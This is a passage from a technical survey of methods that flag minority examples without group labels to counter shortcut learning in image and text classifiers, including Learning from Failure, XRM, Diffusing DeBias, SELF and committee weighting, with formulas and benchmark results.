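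As a model becomes surer of the shortcut, cross-entropy training concentrates more on the examples that break it, which ends the period when the model has learned only the shortcut. If the model gives probability $p$ to the recorded label, the loss is $-\ln p$, and it pushes that label's score up with a strength of $1-p$. For example, if 950 of 1,000 examples follow the shortcut and the model gives $p=0.9$ to those and $p=0.1$ to the other 50, the majority examples push with a total strength of $950\times0.1=95$ and the minority examples with $50\times0.9=45$, about a third of the whole. When the probabilities later reach 0.99 and 0.01, the totals are 9.5 and 49.5, so the 50 minority examples supply 84% of the push.

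Under this pressure, the network may memorize particular images, which removes them from the error set but does not help it classify a new waterbird on land. Or it may learn the core feature, which lets it classify new minority images correctly too. Testing the model on held-out images guards against memorization, but not against the model learning the core feature.

Some researchers use a smaller network or a heavier penalty on large parameters, but Pezeshki and colleagues object that these settings must be tuned as precisely as the stopping time. The five methods below instead act on the loss, the labels, the training images, or the features, or are applied after training.

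### Learning from Failure: a loss that favors easy examples

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. One is the reference model, which should follow the shortcut as closely as possible, and the other is the model they intend to use. The reference model minimizes *generalized cross-entropy*, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018 for training on data with wrong labels:

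$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{GCE}}=-p^{\,q-1}\,\nabla p=p^{\,q}\,\nabla(-\ln p),$$

so the new loss multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^q$. Nam and colleagues took $q=0.7$ from the work on wrong labels. An example with $p=0.9$ then keeps 0.93 of its gradient, while one with $p=0.1$ keeps only 0.20. The table shows the effect on the push towards the recorded label.

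| Probability $p$ | Push under cross-entropy, $1-p$ | Factor $p^{0.7}$ | Push under generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, the push keeps growing as the model becomes more wrong. Under the generalized loss, it peaks near $p=0.41$ and shrinks as $p$ falls further, so an example that the model confidently gets wrong has almost no influence. In the calculation with 950 and 50 examples, the exceptions supply 9% of the push at the earlier stage instead of 32%, and 17% at the later stage instead of 84%. Little therefore pushes the network away from the shortcut once it has adopted it. But the push never reaches zero, so the loss delays the learning of minority examples and does not rule it out.

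The second network minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that depends on both networks. With $\ell_B$ for the reference model's cross-entropy on an example and $\ell_D$ for the second network's, the *relative difficulty* is

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 and the second network gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.77. For a waterbird on water, if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, the losses are 0.05 and 0.22 and the weight is 0.19. Learning from Failure therefore gives each example a continuous score instead of flagging a set of examples, so there is no threshold to choose.

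Nam and colleagues tested whether the special loss caused the improvement. They used handwritten digits in which each digit had its own color in 99% of the training images, and two sets of small photographs in which each type of object had its own type of corruption, such as fog or blur. In the test images, each combination of attributes was equally common.

| Training data | Standard training | Learning from Failure with ordinary cross-entropy | Learning from Failure |
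|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| Corrupted photographs, first set | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| Corrupted photographs, second set | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.3% |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the reference model used ordinary cross-entropy. That model had partly learned the digits and correctly classified about half of those in an unusual color. The model with the generalized loss did little better than random guessing on them. The reference model is supposed to get these digits wrong so that they can be identified as exceptions.

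The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues reversed the task on the same colored digits, so that the network had to name the color and the digit was the misleading attribute. Standard training then reached 99.97% accuracy, and the losses of majority and minority examples were almost indistinguishable during training. The reference model therefore could not identify the minority examples by their losses, but standard training needed no correction.

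Training two networks that depend on each other can be unstable. The example weights change at every step, and Nam and colleagues had to smooth the losses with a moving average to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues argue that interleaving the updates of two models generally destabilizes training, and they chose a fixed error set for JTT partly for that reason. Learning from Failure has a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds, about five points above standard training and nine below JTT, according to figures that Pezeshki and colleagues collected from earlier papers.

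### XRM: twins that copy each other's mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues deal with memorization and the core feature separately. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), starts with two identical classifiers, called twins, and trains each on a random half of the training examples. For any example, the twin that didn't train on it can therefore make a prediction without having memorized it.

Besides holding out half the data from each twin, XRM changes the training labels in a way that makes the twins worse at recognizing birds. Standard training on Waterbirds gives a worst-group accuracy of about 62%, so without this change the twins would classify many unseen minority images correctly, and XRM would group those images with the majority.

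At every training step, each example receives a prediction from the twin that does not train on it. Let $p^{\text{out}}$ be the probability that this twin gives to its preferred class, and $K$ the number of classes. XRM replaces the example's current label with that class with probability

$$\left(p^{\text{out}}-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, this equals $2p^{\text{out}}-1$. A prediction at 0.9 replaces the label with probability 0.8, one at 0.6 with probability 0.2, and one at 0.5 never. The correction for $K$ matters at the start of training, when an untrained model gives every class the same probability and its mistakes are uninformative. If the twin predicts the current label, the replacement has no effect.

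The first twin's half contains about 28 images of waterbirds on land, about 92 of landbirds on water, and more than 2,200 in which the background matches the bird. The second twin's half has a similar mix, so the second twin also soon learns that land means landbird. If it predicts "landbird" with probability 0.9 for a waterbird on land in the first twin's half, the first twin's label for that image has an 80% chance of changing to "landbird". If the prediction stays at 0.9, the chance that the original label survives three steps is below 1%.

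The first twin now trains on a picture of land labeled "landbird", so a counterexample to the shortcut has become an example of it. The first twin's predictions then follow the background more closely, and it replaces more labels in the second twin's half, which makes the second twin follow the background more closely too. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. Cross-entropy training normally pushes a model increasingly hard to fit the exceptions, but here the exceptions disappear from the training labels. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two minority groups, and the number of changed labels leveled off during training. Training longer therefore does no harm, and XRM has no stopping time to tune.

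Once the twins have finished, XRM flags every example that at least one of them misclassifies:

$$e(x,y)=\big[f^a(x)\neq y\big]\;\lor\;\big[f^b(x)\neq y\big].$$

This *cross-mistake rule* flags an example if either twin misclassifies it, because each training example was held out from only one twin and the other may have fitted it. Neither twin trained on the separate validation set, so XRM can flag examples there too. Combining the flag with the class gives two inferred groups per class, which can replace the true groups in group DRO.

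The label $y$ in the rule must be the original label, because the twins' predictions mostly match the changed labels. The short program at the end of the XRM paper overwrites the training labels during training and then applies the rule to the overwritten labels, so anyone who copies it should keep a separate copy of the originals.

An experiment with composite images gives the most direct evidence that the twins learn only the shortcut. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a coat or a dress at the bottom, and the digit matched the clothing in 99% of the training images. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the digit with an average image and measured how much the models' outputs still varied with the clothing. A standard model's outputs varied somewhat, but XRM's hardly did, so XRM had learned almost nothing besides the digit. Group DRO with the inferred groups then reached a worst-group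 accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 85.3% with the true groups and 50.7% for standard training. Pezeshki and colleagues also tried removing the two parts of XRM, holding out data and replacing labels, and found that it needed both.

XRM takes about as much computation as one standard training run. On Waterbirds it took ten minutes on a single processor, while a competing method, Learning to Split, took about 20 hours. The ten minutes cover only one setting, and Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten for each dataset and chose among them by the number of changed labels. For the main image benchmarks, they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen ResNet-50. A linear layer cannot memorize a dataset as large as CelebA, so those results are a weaker test of the defense against memorization than training the whole network would have been.

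The echo chamber strengthens whatever the twins learn first, so XRM, like EIIL, cannot find minority examples if that is the core feature.

### Diffusing DeBias: a reference model that never sees the real images

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference model from memorizing minority images by training it only on artificial images, then applies it to the real training set. The model can fit every artificial image perfectly without memorizing any real ones.

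The artificial images come from a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Here it also receives a class label, which tells it whether to produce a "waterbird" or a "landbird". Since 95% of the real waterbirds are on water, most of the generated ones are too. This tendency is useful for a reference model, though people who want fair or varied pictures consider it a defect.

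A setting called *guidance* can exaggerate the tendency. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise in the picture once with the class label and once without it. The method then combines the two estimates as

$$\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{with label}}-w\,\epsilon_{\text{without label}}.$$

With $w=0$ the label has its ordinary effect. A larger $w$ moves the picture further towards whatever distinguishes the class from the data as a whole, which in Waterbirds includes the background. Ciranni and colleagues got a final worst-group accuracy of 87.9% with $w=0$ and 90.8% with $w=1$. Values of 2 and above were also worse than 1, possibly because strong guidance makes the pictures less varied.

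The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the diffusion model on the real images and their class labels.
2. Generate 1,000 images per class.
3. Train the reference model on these images with ordinary cross-entropy.
4. Apply it to the real training images and flag those it misclassifies with an unusually high loss.

An example counts as unusual if its loss exceeds $\mu+\gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss over the training set and $\gamma$ is usually 3. For example, if the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the threshold is 1.4, so the method flags a misclassified image only if the reference model gives its label a probability below 25%.

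This filter helps most when minority examples are very rare. In one dataset, the task is to classify 19,200 photographs of faces as young or old, and gender predicts the label in 99.5% of them. Only 96 images break the link, so ordinary mistakes would outnumber them even at a low error rate. The filter raised the final model's accuracy on test faces that break the link from 71.4% to 74.7%, although the results varied by one to two points between runs. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the images are exceptions, flagging every error worked about as well (90.3%, compared with 90.8% with the filter).

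Ciranni and colleagues also froze their reference model's parameters and used it in place of the one in Learning from Failure, keeping the same formula for the weight $W$. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6%, compared with 78.0% for the original method. Differences in training settings may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the original reference model had learned too much about the minority images.

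A reference model trained on generated images may still learn more than the shortcut. A diffusion model that reproduced its training data faithfully would put about 50 of 1,000 waterbirds on land, and a classifier could learn something about birds from those. Ciranni and colleagues expect the shortcut to dominate when it holds in about 95% of the examples or more. To check, they had two people look for the shortcut in the generated images and counted the words in automatic captions, where "water" and "land" appeared often. Sampling settings also affect how strongly a diffusion model exaggerates a correlation, and some settings weaken the correlation.

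Training the diffusion model is slow. It took about 14 hours on one processor for the 19,200 faces, even after the team had shrunk the images to 64 by 64 pixels. With a very small dataset, the generated pictures may be too poor to use. The number of generated images matters less, since using 100 instead of 2,000 still gave 86.3% on Waterbirds. Another source of false alarms is that the reference model learns from small generated pictures but is then applied to real photographs, so some of its mistakes may come from that difference and have nothing to do with the groups. The whole procedure did not reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with no deliberate shortcut, where it reached 84.2%, compared with 83.3% for standard training.

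### Project-Probe-Aggregate: removing the class from the features

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes class information from the reference model's input. The method starts from CLIP, an existing model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. The vector for the phrase "a photo of a waterbird" lies in a similar direction to the vectors of waterbird photographs, so the phrase gives the direction of the class without any labelled images.

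Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the text vectors of the class names. The matrix

$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

removes from an image vector $x$ everything that lies along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The reference model is a linear classifier that receives only $\Pi x$. Its loss includes a correction for class frequency, because otherwise it could do well on Waterbirds by usually answering "landbird". As in JTT, the flagged set consists of the training images that it misclassifies.

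For example, suppose each image is represented by two numbers, the first measuring how much it resembles a waterbird and the second how much water it shows. A waterbird on water might be $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a waterbird on land $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the vector for the class name points exactly along the first axis, the projection sets the first number to zero, leaving $(0, 0.6)$ and $(0, -0.6)$. A classifier trained on projected vectors has to use the water, so it gets the first image right and the second wrong.

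Zhu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the spurious feature in a model that has all the core features, and $\gamma'$ its weight after the projection has removed some of them. Then

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s},$$

where $r_s$ is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining core features cannot predict, and $r_o$ is the same part of the contribution that the projection removed. Statisticians know this effect as omitted-variable bias: if a regression lacks a relevant variable, a correlated one takes over its role. Suppose both quantities are always $+1$ or $-1$, no core features remain, and the two agree in 95% of the examples. The added term is then $0.95-0.05=0.90$. If they agreed only half the time, it would be zero and the projection would not make the model rely more on the shortcut.

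The theorem assumes that the projection affects only core features. That may not hold for CLIP, since the text vector for "waterbird" could point partly towards water. The projection would then remove some of the shortcut along with the bird features. In the experiments, with all other steps unchanged, the projection still raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 84.3% on Waterbirds and from 70.0% to 91.1% on CelebA. Using the true groups gave 86.8% and 91.5%.

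The reason the projection helps is less obvious, because a standard linear classifier on the same CLIP features already got most of the worst group wrong. Its worst-group test accuracy was 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA, so few minority images remained for the projection to turn into errors. On Waterbirds, the flagged set had much better precision than JTT's and only slightly better recall. This is probably because a classifier that can't use the bird makes fewer mistakes on majority images. For example, it would classify an oddly shaped waterbird on water correctly, because it uses only the water. In the Bayes calculation from the previous section, this corresponds to a lower departure rate $\varepsilon$ among majority examples.

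Training takes little compute because CLIP stays frozen. With the smaller of the two main CLIP models, the final classifier has 4,096 trainable parameters. But the method requires a pretrained model with a text encoder, and class names that this encoder represents well. A specialist category that rarely appears in captions, or a class defined only by a code number, would give a poor direction to remove. Zhu and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to select their models wherever a validation set existed, so most of their results still depend on some group labels.

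### Perturbation sensitivity: blurring the image after training

The remedies described so far all try to stop the reference model from fitting minority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) lets the model fit them and looks for signs of how it fit them. Kumar argues that a fully trained network classifies majority examples by a shared rule, such as one based on the background, but has to fit the exceptions one at a time. A fit that depends on the details of one image should break more easily when those details change.

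To test each image, Kumar blurs it and checks whether the predicted class changes. With $f$ for the trained model and $T$ for the blur, the flag is

$$s_i=\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max f(T(x_i))\neq\arg\max f(x_i)\big].$$

The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 21-by-21-pixel square around it, which is about a tenth of the image's width. This removes fine detail but keeps large shapes and colors. A forest is still green and a lake still blue, but a bird's beak and feet are hard to make out.

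The formula contains no label. But if the model fits its training data perfectly, its prediction for each unblurred image is the recorded label, so a prediction that changes after blurring is an error on the blurred image. The flagged set is then JTT's error set, computed on blurred images.

The method needs only two predictions per image from an already trained model. It requires no stopping time, score threshold or special loss. Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and trains a second model, sampling equally often from each part. On Waterbirds, the blur changed predictions about ten times as often for minority images as for majority ones, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing the true groups in the same setup gave 85.8%, so using the flags achieved about four fifths of the gain from using the true groups.

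These results do not establish that memorization is the cause. The blur removes detail from the bird and leaves the background largely intact. If the network had learned to recognize a waterbird on land by its beak, the blur would hide the beak, and the background would switch the prediction to "landbird". The image would be flagged even though the network had used the core feature and memorized nothing. Blurring new minority images that the model classifies correctly could separate the two explanations. The model cannot have memorized those images, so if their predictions changed just as often, memorization would not be needed to explain the signal.

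On Waterbirds, the shortcut is larger than the core feature, so blurring preserves it better. In the chest X-rays from the first section, the shortcut is a thin tube. Blurring might erase the tube and change the predictions for patients who have one, who make up most of the positive cases. The method would then flag the wrong group. Someone who doesn't know what the shortcut looks like has no obvious way to choose a perturbation that leaves it intact.

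Kumar presents the work as a single observation and lists its limitations. The experiments cover one dataset with one random seed. They do not vary the size of the blur or compare the method with others under the same conditions. Kumar also says the signal seems weaker at earlier stages of training, which would fit the memorization explanation, but calls this evidence preliminary and gives no figures.

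## How does disagreement between models flag examples?

Kumar's blur test compares two predictions, but on training images that the model has fitted, the first prediction is the same as the recorded label. Predictions on held-out images don't depend on those images' labels, so two models can disagree about an image before anyone has labeled it. If they disagree mostly about minority examples, a researcher can use the disagreement to search unlabeled data for such examples and pay to label only the ones found.

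In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues built on this idea with a method called *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF). Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels to balance its held-out set, and SELF replaces that set with a small number of high-scoring examples.

### Selective last-layer finetuning

SELF starts from a network that has finished standard training. Three steps follow:

1. Score every example in a held-out set.
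2. Take the $n$ examples with the highest scores and request their class labels.
3. Continue training the final layer on those $n$ examples, sampling each class equally often, while the other layers stay fixed.

For a held-out set $X$, two outputs $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, and a cost $c$ that measures how far apart they are, the flagged set is

$$D=\underset{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\sum_{x\in S}c\big(f(x),g(x)\big).$$

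Unlike DFR, SELF keeps the final layer's old weights as its starting point, because a new layer could easily overfit such a small set.

SELF flags held-out examples, whereas JTT and most of the other methods described so far flag training examples. Neither of SELF's models has trained on the examples it scores, so a minority example can't go unflagged because a model memorized it. This requires setting data aside. LaBonte and colleagues used half of each benchmark's validation set as the held-out data and the other half, with group labels, to choose the settings.

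They tried 20, 100 and 500 for $n$. The largest value is 1.2% of the held-out examples on MultiNLI, 2.2% on CivilComments and 5.0% on CelebA, but 83% on Waterbirds, which has only 600 held-out images. The paper's headline claim is that SELF needs less than 3% of the held-out class labels. That holds for the four benchmarks combined, where four sets of 500 make up 2.7% of 74,355 examples. On Waterbirds, a flagged set of 500 leaves out only 100 images, so the score can have little effect on which images are flagged.

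The choice of examples matters because refitting the last layer does not help by itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting did not improve on standard training when the held-out set had the same balance of groups as the training set. They describe SELF's score as a stand-in for group labels.

### Four ways to score an example

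LaBonte and colleagues compared four scores. Two measure a model's output against the recorded label, and two measure it against another model's output.

| Score | First output | Second output | Cost | Class labels needed for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | fully trained model | recorded label | cross-entropy | all held-out examples |
| Early-stop misclassification | early-stopped model | recorded label | cross-entropy | all held-out examples |
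| Dropout disagreement | fully trained model | same model with dropout | KL divergence | none |
| Early-stop disagreement | fully trained model | early-stopped model | KL divergence | none |

Early-stop misclassification is JTT's signal applied to held-out data. SELF, however, always flags the $n$ examples with the highest loss. It therefore leaves out some errors if the model makes more than $n$, and if the model makes fewer, it includes examples the model classifies correctly but with low confidence.

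The early-stopped model is a checkpoint from standard training, so it needs no separate training run. LaBonte and colleagues saved checkpoints after 10%, 20% and 50% of training (10, 20 and 50 epochs on Waterbirds) and chose among the three by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If one model gives the classes probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and the other gives them $q_1,\dots,q_K$, then

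$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose the fully trained model gives a held-out image probabilities of 0.9 for "landbird" and 0.1 for "waterbird". If the early-stopped model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. If it gives 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.55. Both models predict "landbird" in the first case, but the divergence is still well above zero, so SELF can flag an example even when the two models predict the same class.

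Dropout sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero. Researchers normally use it during training to prevent overfitting, but SELF applies it when the trained model makes predictions, and only to the final layer. LaBonte and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, the final layer predicts from about a tenth of its usual features.

A small example shows why this might affect minority images more. Suppose a model has nine equally strong features, five that respond to a bird's shape and four that respond to the background. For a waterbird on water, all nine favor the correct class, so removing some of them cannot flip the prediction. For a waterbird on land, five features favor "waterbird" and four favor "landbird". With a dropout rate of 0.5, the surviving background features outnumber the surviving shape features in about 25% of random draws, and the prediction flips.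 The prediction for a majority image can also flip if its features conflict for another reason, such as an odd posture or a misleading color.

The workshop paper *Dropout Disagreement* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2022) came first. It retrained the last layer on held-out images for which a model's predictions with and without dropout differed. According to its poster, this gave 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over five runs, with 48 requested class labels and no group labels for retraining. DFR reached 91.8% with 599 class labels and 599 group labels, and standard training reached 71.3%. The overall reduction in class labels is less certain because two versions of the abstract differ. One reports 94% of DFR's performance with up to 21 times fewer class labels, and the other reports 95% with up to 7.5 times fewer.

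LaBonte and colleagues suggest that loss and disagreement select different examples. Loss is highest on the hardest or noisiest examples, while disagreement is largest on the examples the models are most uncertain about. Researchers in active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labeling, have long preferred uncertain ones.

### When minority examples must produce more disagreement

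A theorem in the 2023 paper gives conditions under which disagreement is larger on a minority example than on a comparable majority example. It covers two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, and treats the final layer as a weighted sum:

$$\hat f=\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}+\beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}+\phi_{\text{junk}}.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{core}}$ is the core feature, $\phi_{\text{sp}}$ the spurious feature, and $\phi_{\text{junk}}$ the total of the junk features, all functions of the input $x$. Junk features are everything else the network has learned. The spurious feature has the same sign as the label on majority examples and the opposite sign on minority examples. The model predicts class $+1$ with probability $(b\hat f(x)+1)/2$, where $b$ is a positive constant that sets how quickly confidence grows.

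The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Both models have learned exactly the same features and differ only in the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
- The sum $\alpha+\beta$ is the same in both models, so the one that relies more on the shortcut relies correspondingly less on the core feature.
- There is no label noise, which means that the sign of the core feature always matches the recorded label.
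- The two examples have the same label, the same core feature, the same total of junk features, and spurious features of equal size but opposite sign.

The theorem measures disagreement by *total variation distance*, which for two classes is simply the difference between the models' probabilities for class $+1$. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the models' spurious weights. Their core weights then differ by $-\delta$, and the junk features cancel. Subtracting one output from the other gives $\delta(\phi_{\text{sp}}-\phi_{\text{core}})$, so the disagreement on any example is

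$$\frac{b}{2}\,|\delta|\,\big|\phi_{\text{core}}(x)-\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)\big|.$$

One line of the published proof has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but the lines after it agree with this result.

On a minority example, the two features have opposite signs, so the distance between them is the sum of their sizes. On a majority example, it is only the difference between their sizes. The disagreement on the minority example is therefore larger by

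$$b\,|\delta|\,\min\big(|\phi_{\text{core}}|,|\phi_{\text{sp}}|\big).$$

Suppose that a waterbird has a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of 0.8 on water or $-0.8$ on land, and that $b=1$. Model A gives the core feature a weight of 0.4 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.6. Model B has these weights the other way round. Leaving out the junk features, the probabilities for "waterbird" are:

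| Image | Model A | Model B | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Model A's output for the waterbird on land, for instance, is $0.4\times1-0.6\times0.8=-0.08$, which gives a probability of $(1-0.08)/2=0.46$. The two disagreements differ by 0.16, which matches the formula's value of $1\times0.2\times0.8$.

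The formula contains only the absolute value of $\delta$, so the disagreement is the same whichever model stopped early. If model A is the early checkpoint, it misclassifies the waterbird on land, so early-stop misclassification finds the image too. If model B is the early checkpoint, it classifies the image correctly, so early-stop misclassification misses it, but the disagreement is still 0.18. Swapping the two models does change KL divergence, but only slightly in this example, from about 0.067 to 0.065 for the minority image and from about 0.005 to 0.004 for the majority image.

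Disagreement can flag worst-group examples only when the two models weight the shortcut differently. If model B had model A's weights, both would give the waterbird on land a 0.46 probability of being a waterbird, so both would be wrong and their disagreement would be zero. A score based on errors would still find the image, because it requires only one model that follows the shortcut.

The theorem compares only matched examples, so a majority example can still outrank a minority one. With the same two models, disagreement is 0.09 on a majority image of a clear waterbird against barely visible water (core feature 1, spurious feature 0.1), but only 0.04 on a minority image of an indistinct waterbird on indistinct land (core feature 0.2, spurious feature $-0.2$). SELF would therefore request a label for the majority image first.

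How well the assumptions fit depends on the score. With dropout in the final layer, the two models have identical features. But dropout removes core and spurious features at the same average rate, so any difference in their relative weight comes from chance. $\alpha+\beta$ also need not stay constant in a particular draw. With early stopping, the features are only approximately the same. LaBonte and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn most of their features early in training, which makes the assumption of identical features more plausible for a checkpoint at 50% than for one at 10%.

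The theorem also uses total variation distance, whereas the method uses KL divergence. If the probability of one class rises from 0.50 to 0.60, or from 0.89 to 0.99, the total variation distance is 0.10 both times. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.020 in the first case and 0.081 in the second, so KL divergence gives more weight to changes near certainty. When LaBonte and colleagues replaced KL divergence with total variation distance in early-stop disagreement, worst-group accuracy changed by less than one point on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but fell from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI and from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of distance except on CelebA, but that exception is large, since it is an 11-point loss on one of four benchmarks.

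### CivilComments, where the worst group gets worse during training

JTT relies on an early model that does badly on the worst group and would improve with further training. LaBonte and colleagues tracked accuracy by group during standard training and found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments instead fell as training went on. The early checkpoint there resembles model B in the example above, the model that relies less on the shortcut.

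The results on CivilComments at first seem to confirm the theorem's prediction for that case. On the version with four groups, early-stop disagreement reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 65.8% for early-stop misclassification and 61.4% for standard training with balanced classes. The misclassification result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points over three runs.

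The reversal cannot be the whole explanation. If the fully trained model relies more on the shortcut than the early one, its errors should identify the worst group better, but selecting comments by those errors gave only 62.7%, the lowest result of the four scores. Both misclassification scores selected a larger share of worst-group comments than early-stop disagreement did, but the final layer could hardly fit the comments they chose. Early-stop disagreement avoided whatever harmed the misclassification scores and gave 79.1%, but choosing comments at random gave 80.5%, so this result is no evidence that early-stop disagreement located the worst group.

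The result for dropout disagreement on CivilComments is uncertain because the main comparison gives 69.9% and an appendix table gives 79%. The lower figure is much closer to the results for the misclassification scores than to the result for early-stop disagreement.

### Committees that vote on the label

With more than two models, a method can count how many of them get an example wrong. Kim, Hwang and colleagues take this approach in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (2022) because they found a single reference model unreliable. On CelebA, the share of minority examples among one classifier's errors changed greatly with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points when only the random starting values differed. Pairs of classifiers with different starting values also disagreed about many minority examples. SELF would use such disagreements as a signal, but Kim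 and colleagues regard them as noise to average out.

Their committee consists of 30 to 40 small classifiers. They all use features from the same frozen network, which was trained on unlabeled images. Each classifier trains on its own random subset of the labeled data. On CelebA, each subset has 300 images. A uniform sample of that size contains two or three blond men on average, so most of the classifiers have few examples of them to learn from.

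If $k$ of the $m$ members predict an example's recorded label correctly, the example receives the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{k/m+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.02.$$

The main classifier then trains on all the examples with these weights. The formula compares each member's prediction with the label, not with the other members' predictions. The table compares the weight with the share of member pairs that disagree, for 40 members and two classes.

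| Members that predict the label correctly | Weight | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 36 | 1.09 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.92 | 51% |
| 4 | 8.33 | 18% |
| 0 | 50.00 | 0% |

An example receives the maximum weight when all committee members make the same mistake, and so don't disagree. An even split produces the most disagreement but a weight of only 1.92. The committee's weight is therefore a smoother version of JTT's error set. It needs a class label for every example, but unlike disagreement between models, it still works when all the models follow the shortcut equally.

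Averaging mainly protects against accidental errors. Suppose one member in ten misclassifies a particular blond woman. If that member were the only reference model, the formula would give the image a weight of 50, compared with 1.09 when the whole committee is used.

With the frozen features and standard training, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 38.5%. Weighting examples by the errors of a single classifier raised it to 64.1%, and weighting them by the committee raised it to 81.3%. The single classifier trained on the full dataset and the committee members on small subsets, so part of the second gain might come from the subsets. But Kim and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy rose with the number of committee members, up to about 40.

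While the main classifier trains, each committee member keeps training on its own small, skewed subset and also learns to imitate the main classifier's outputs on the other examples. As the main classifier improves on some minority examples, more members classify them correctly, so those examples get less weight and the emphasis shifts to the ones that remain difficult. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.3% to 85.5%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds, by contrast, replacing JTT's error set every 10 or 20 epochs with the second model's errors did harm. One possible reason for the difference is that the committee members' training on their own subsets prevents them from moving as far from the shortcut as the main classifier does.

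### Disagreement probability

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, use the word "disagreement" for a comparison between a single model and the label. They train one reference model with generalized cross-entropy, the loss from Learning from Failure that favors easy examples. If one draws a class $\hat y$ at random according to this model's output probabilities, the chance that it differs from the recorded label $y$ is

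$$P(\hat y\neq y\mid x)=1-p(y\mid x).$$

This *disagreement probability* is the quantity Utama and colleagues used in 2020 to weight each example's loss. It requires a label for every example but no second model. Of SELF's four scores, it belongs with misclassification.

What Han and colleagues add is a reason for using this weight. They divide the data into examples that follow the shortcut and examples that break it, and they aim to minimize whichever of the two groups has the higher average loss. As long as the model does worse on the exceptions, that means minimizing the loss on the exceptions alone. Without group labels nobody knows which examples these are, so the method, called DPR, draws each example with a probability proportional to the chance that it is an exception:

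$$r_i=\frac{1-p(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_j\big(1-p(y_j\mid x_j)\big)}.$$

If the reference model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 950 majority examples and 0.10 on 50 minority examples, the numerators add up to 47.5 for the majority and 45 for the minority. The minority examples then supply 49% of the draws instead of 5%. A less biased reference model would separate the groups less; if it gave the correct label a probability of 0.60 on the minority examples, they would supply only 30% of the draws.

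The derivation holds only while the model does worse on the exceptions, but a newly initialized network has about the same loss on both groups. Han and colleagues therefore start the second model from the reference model's parameters. On colored digits where 0.5% of the training images broke the link between digit and color, accuracy was 97.5% with this starting point and 66.5% without it.

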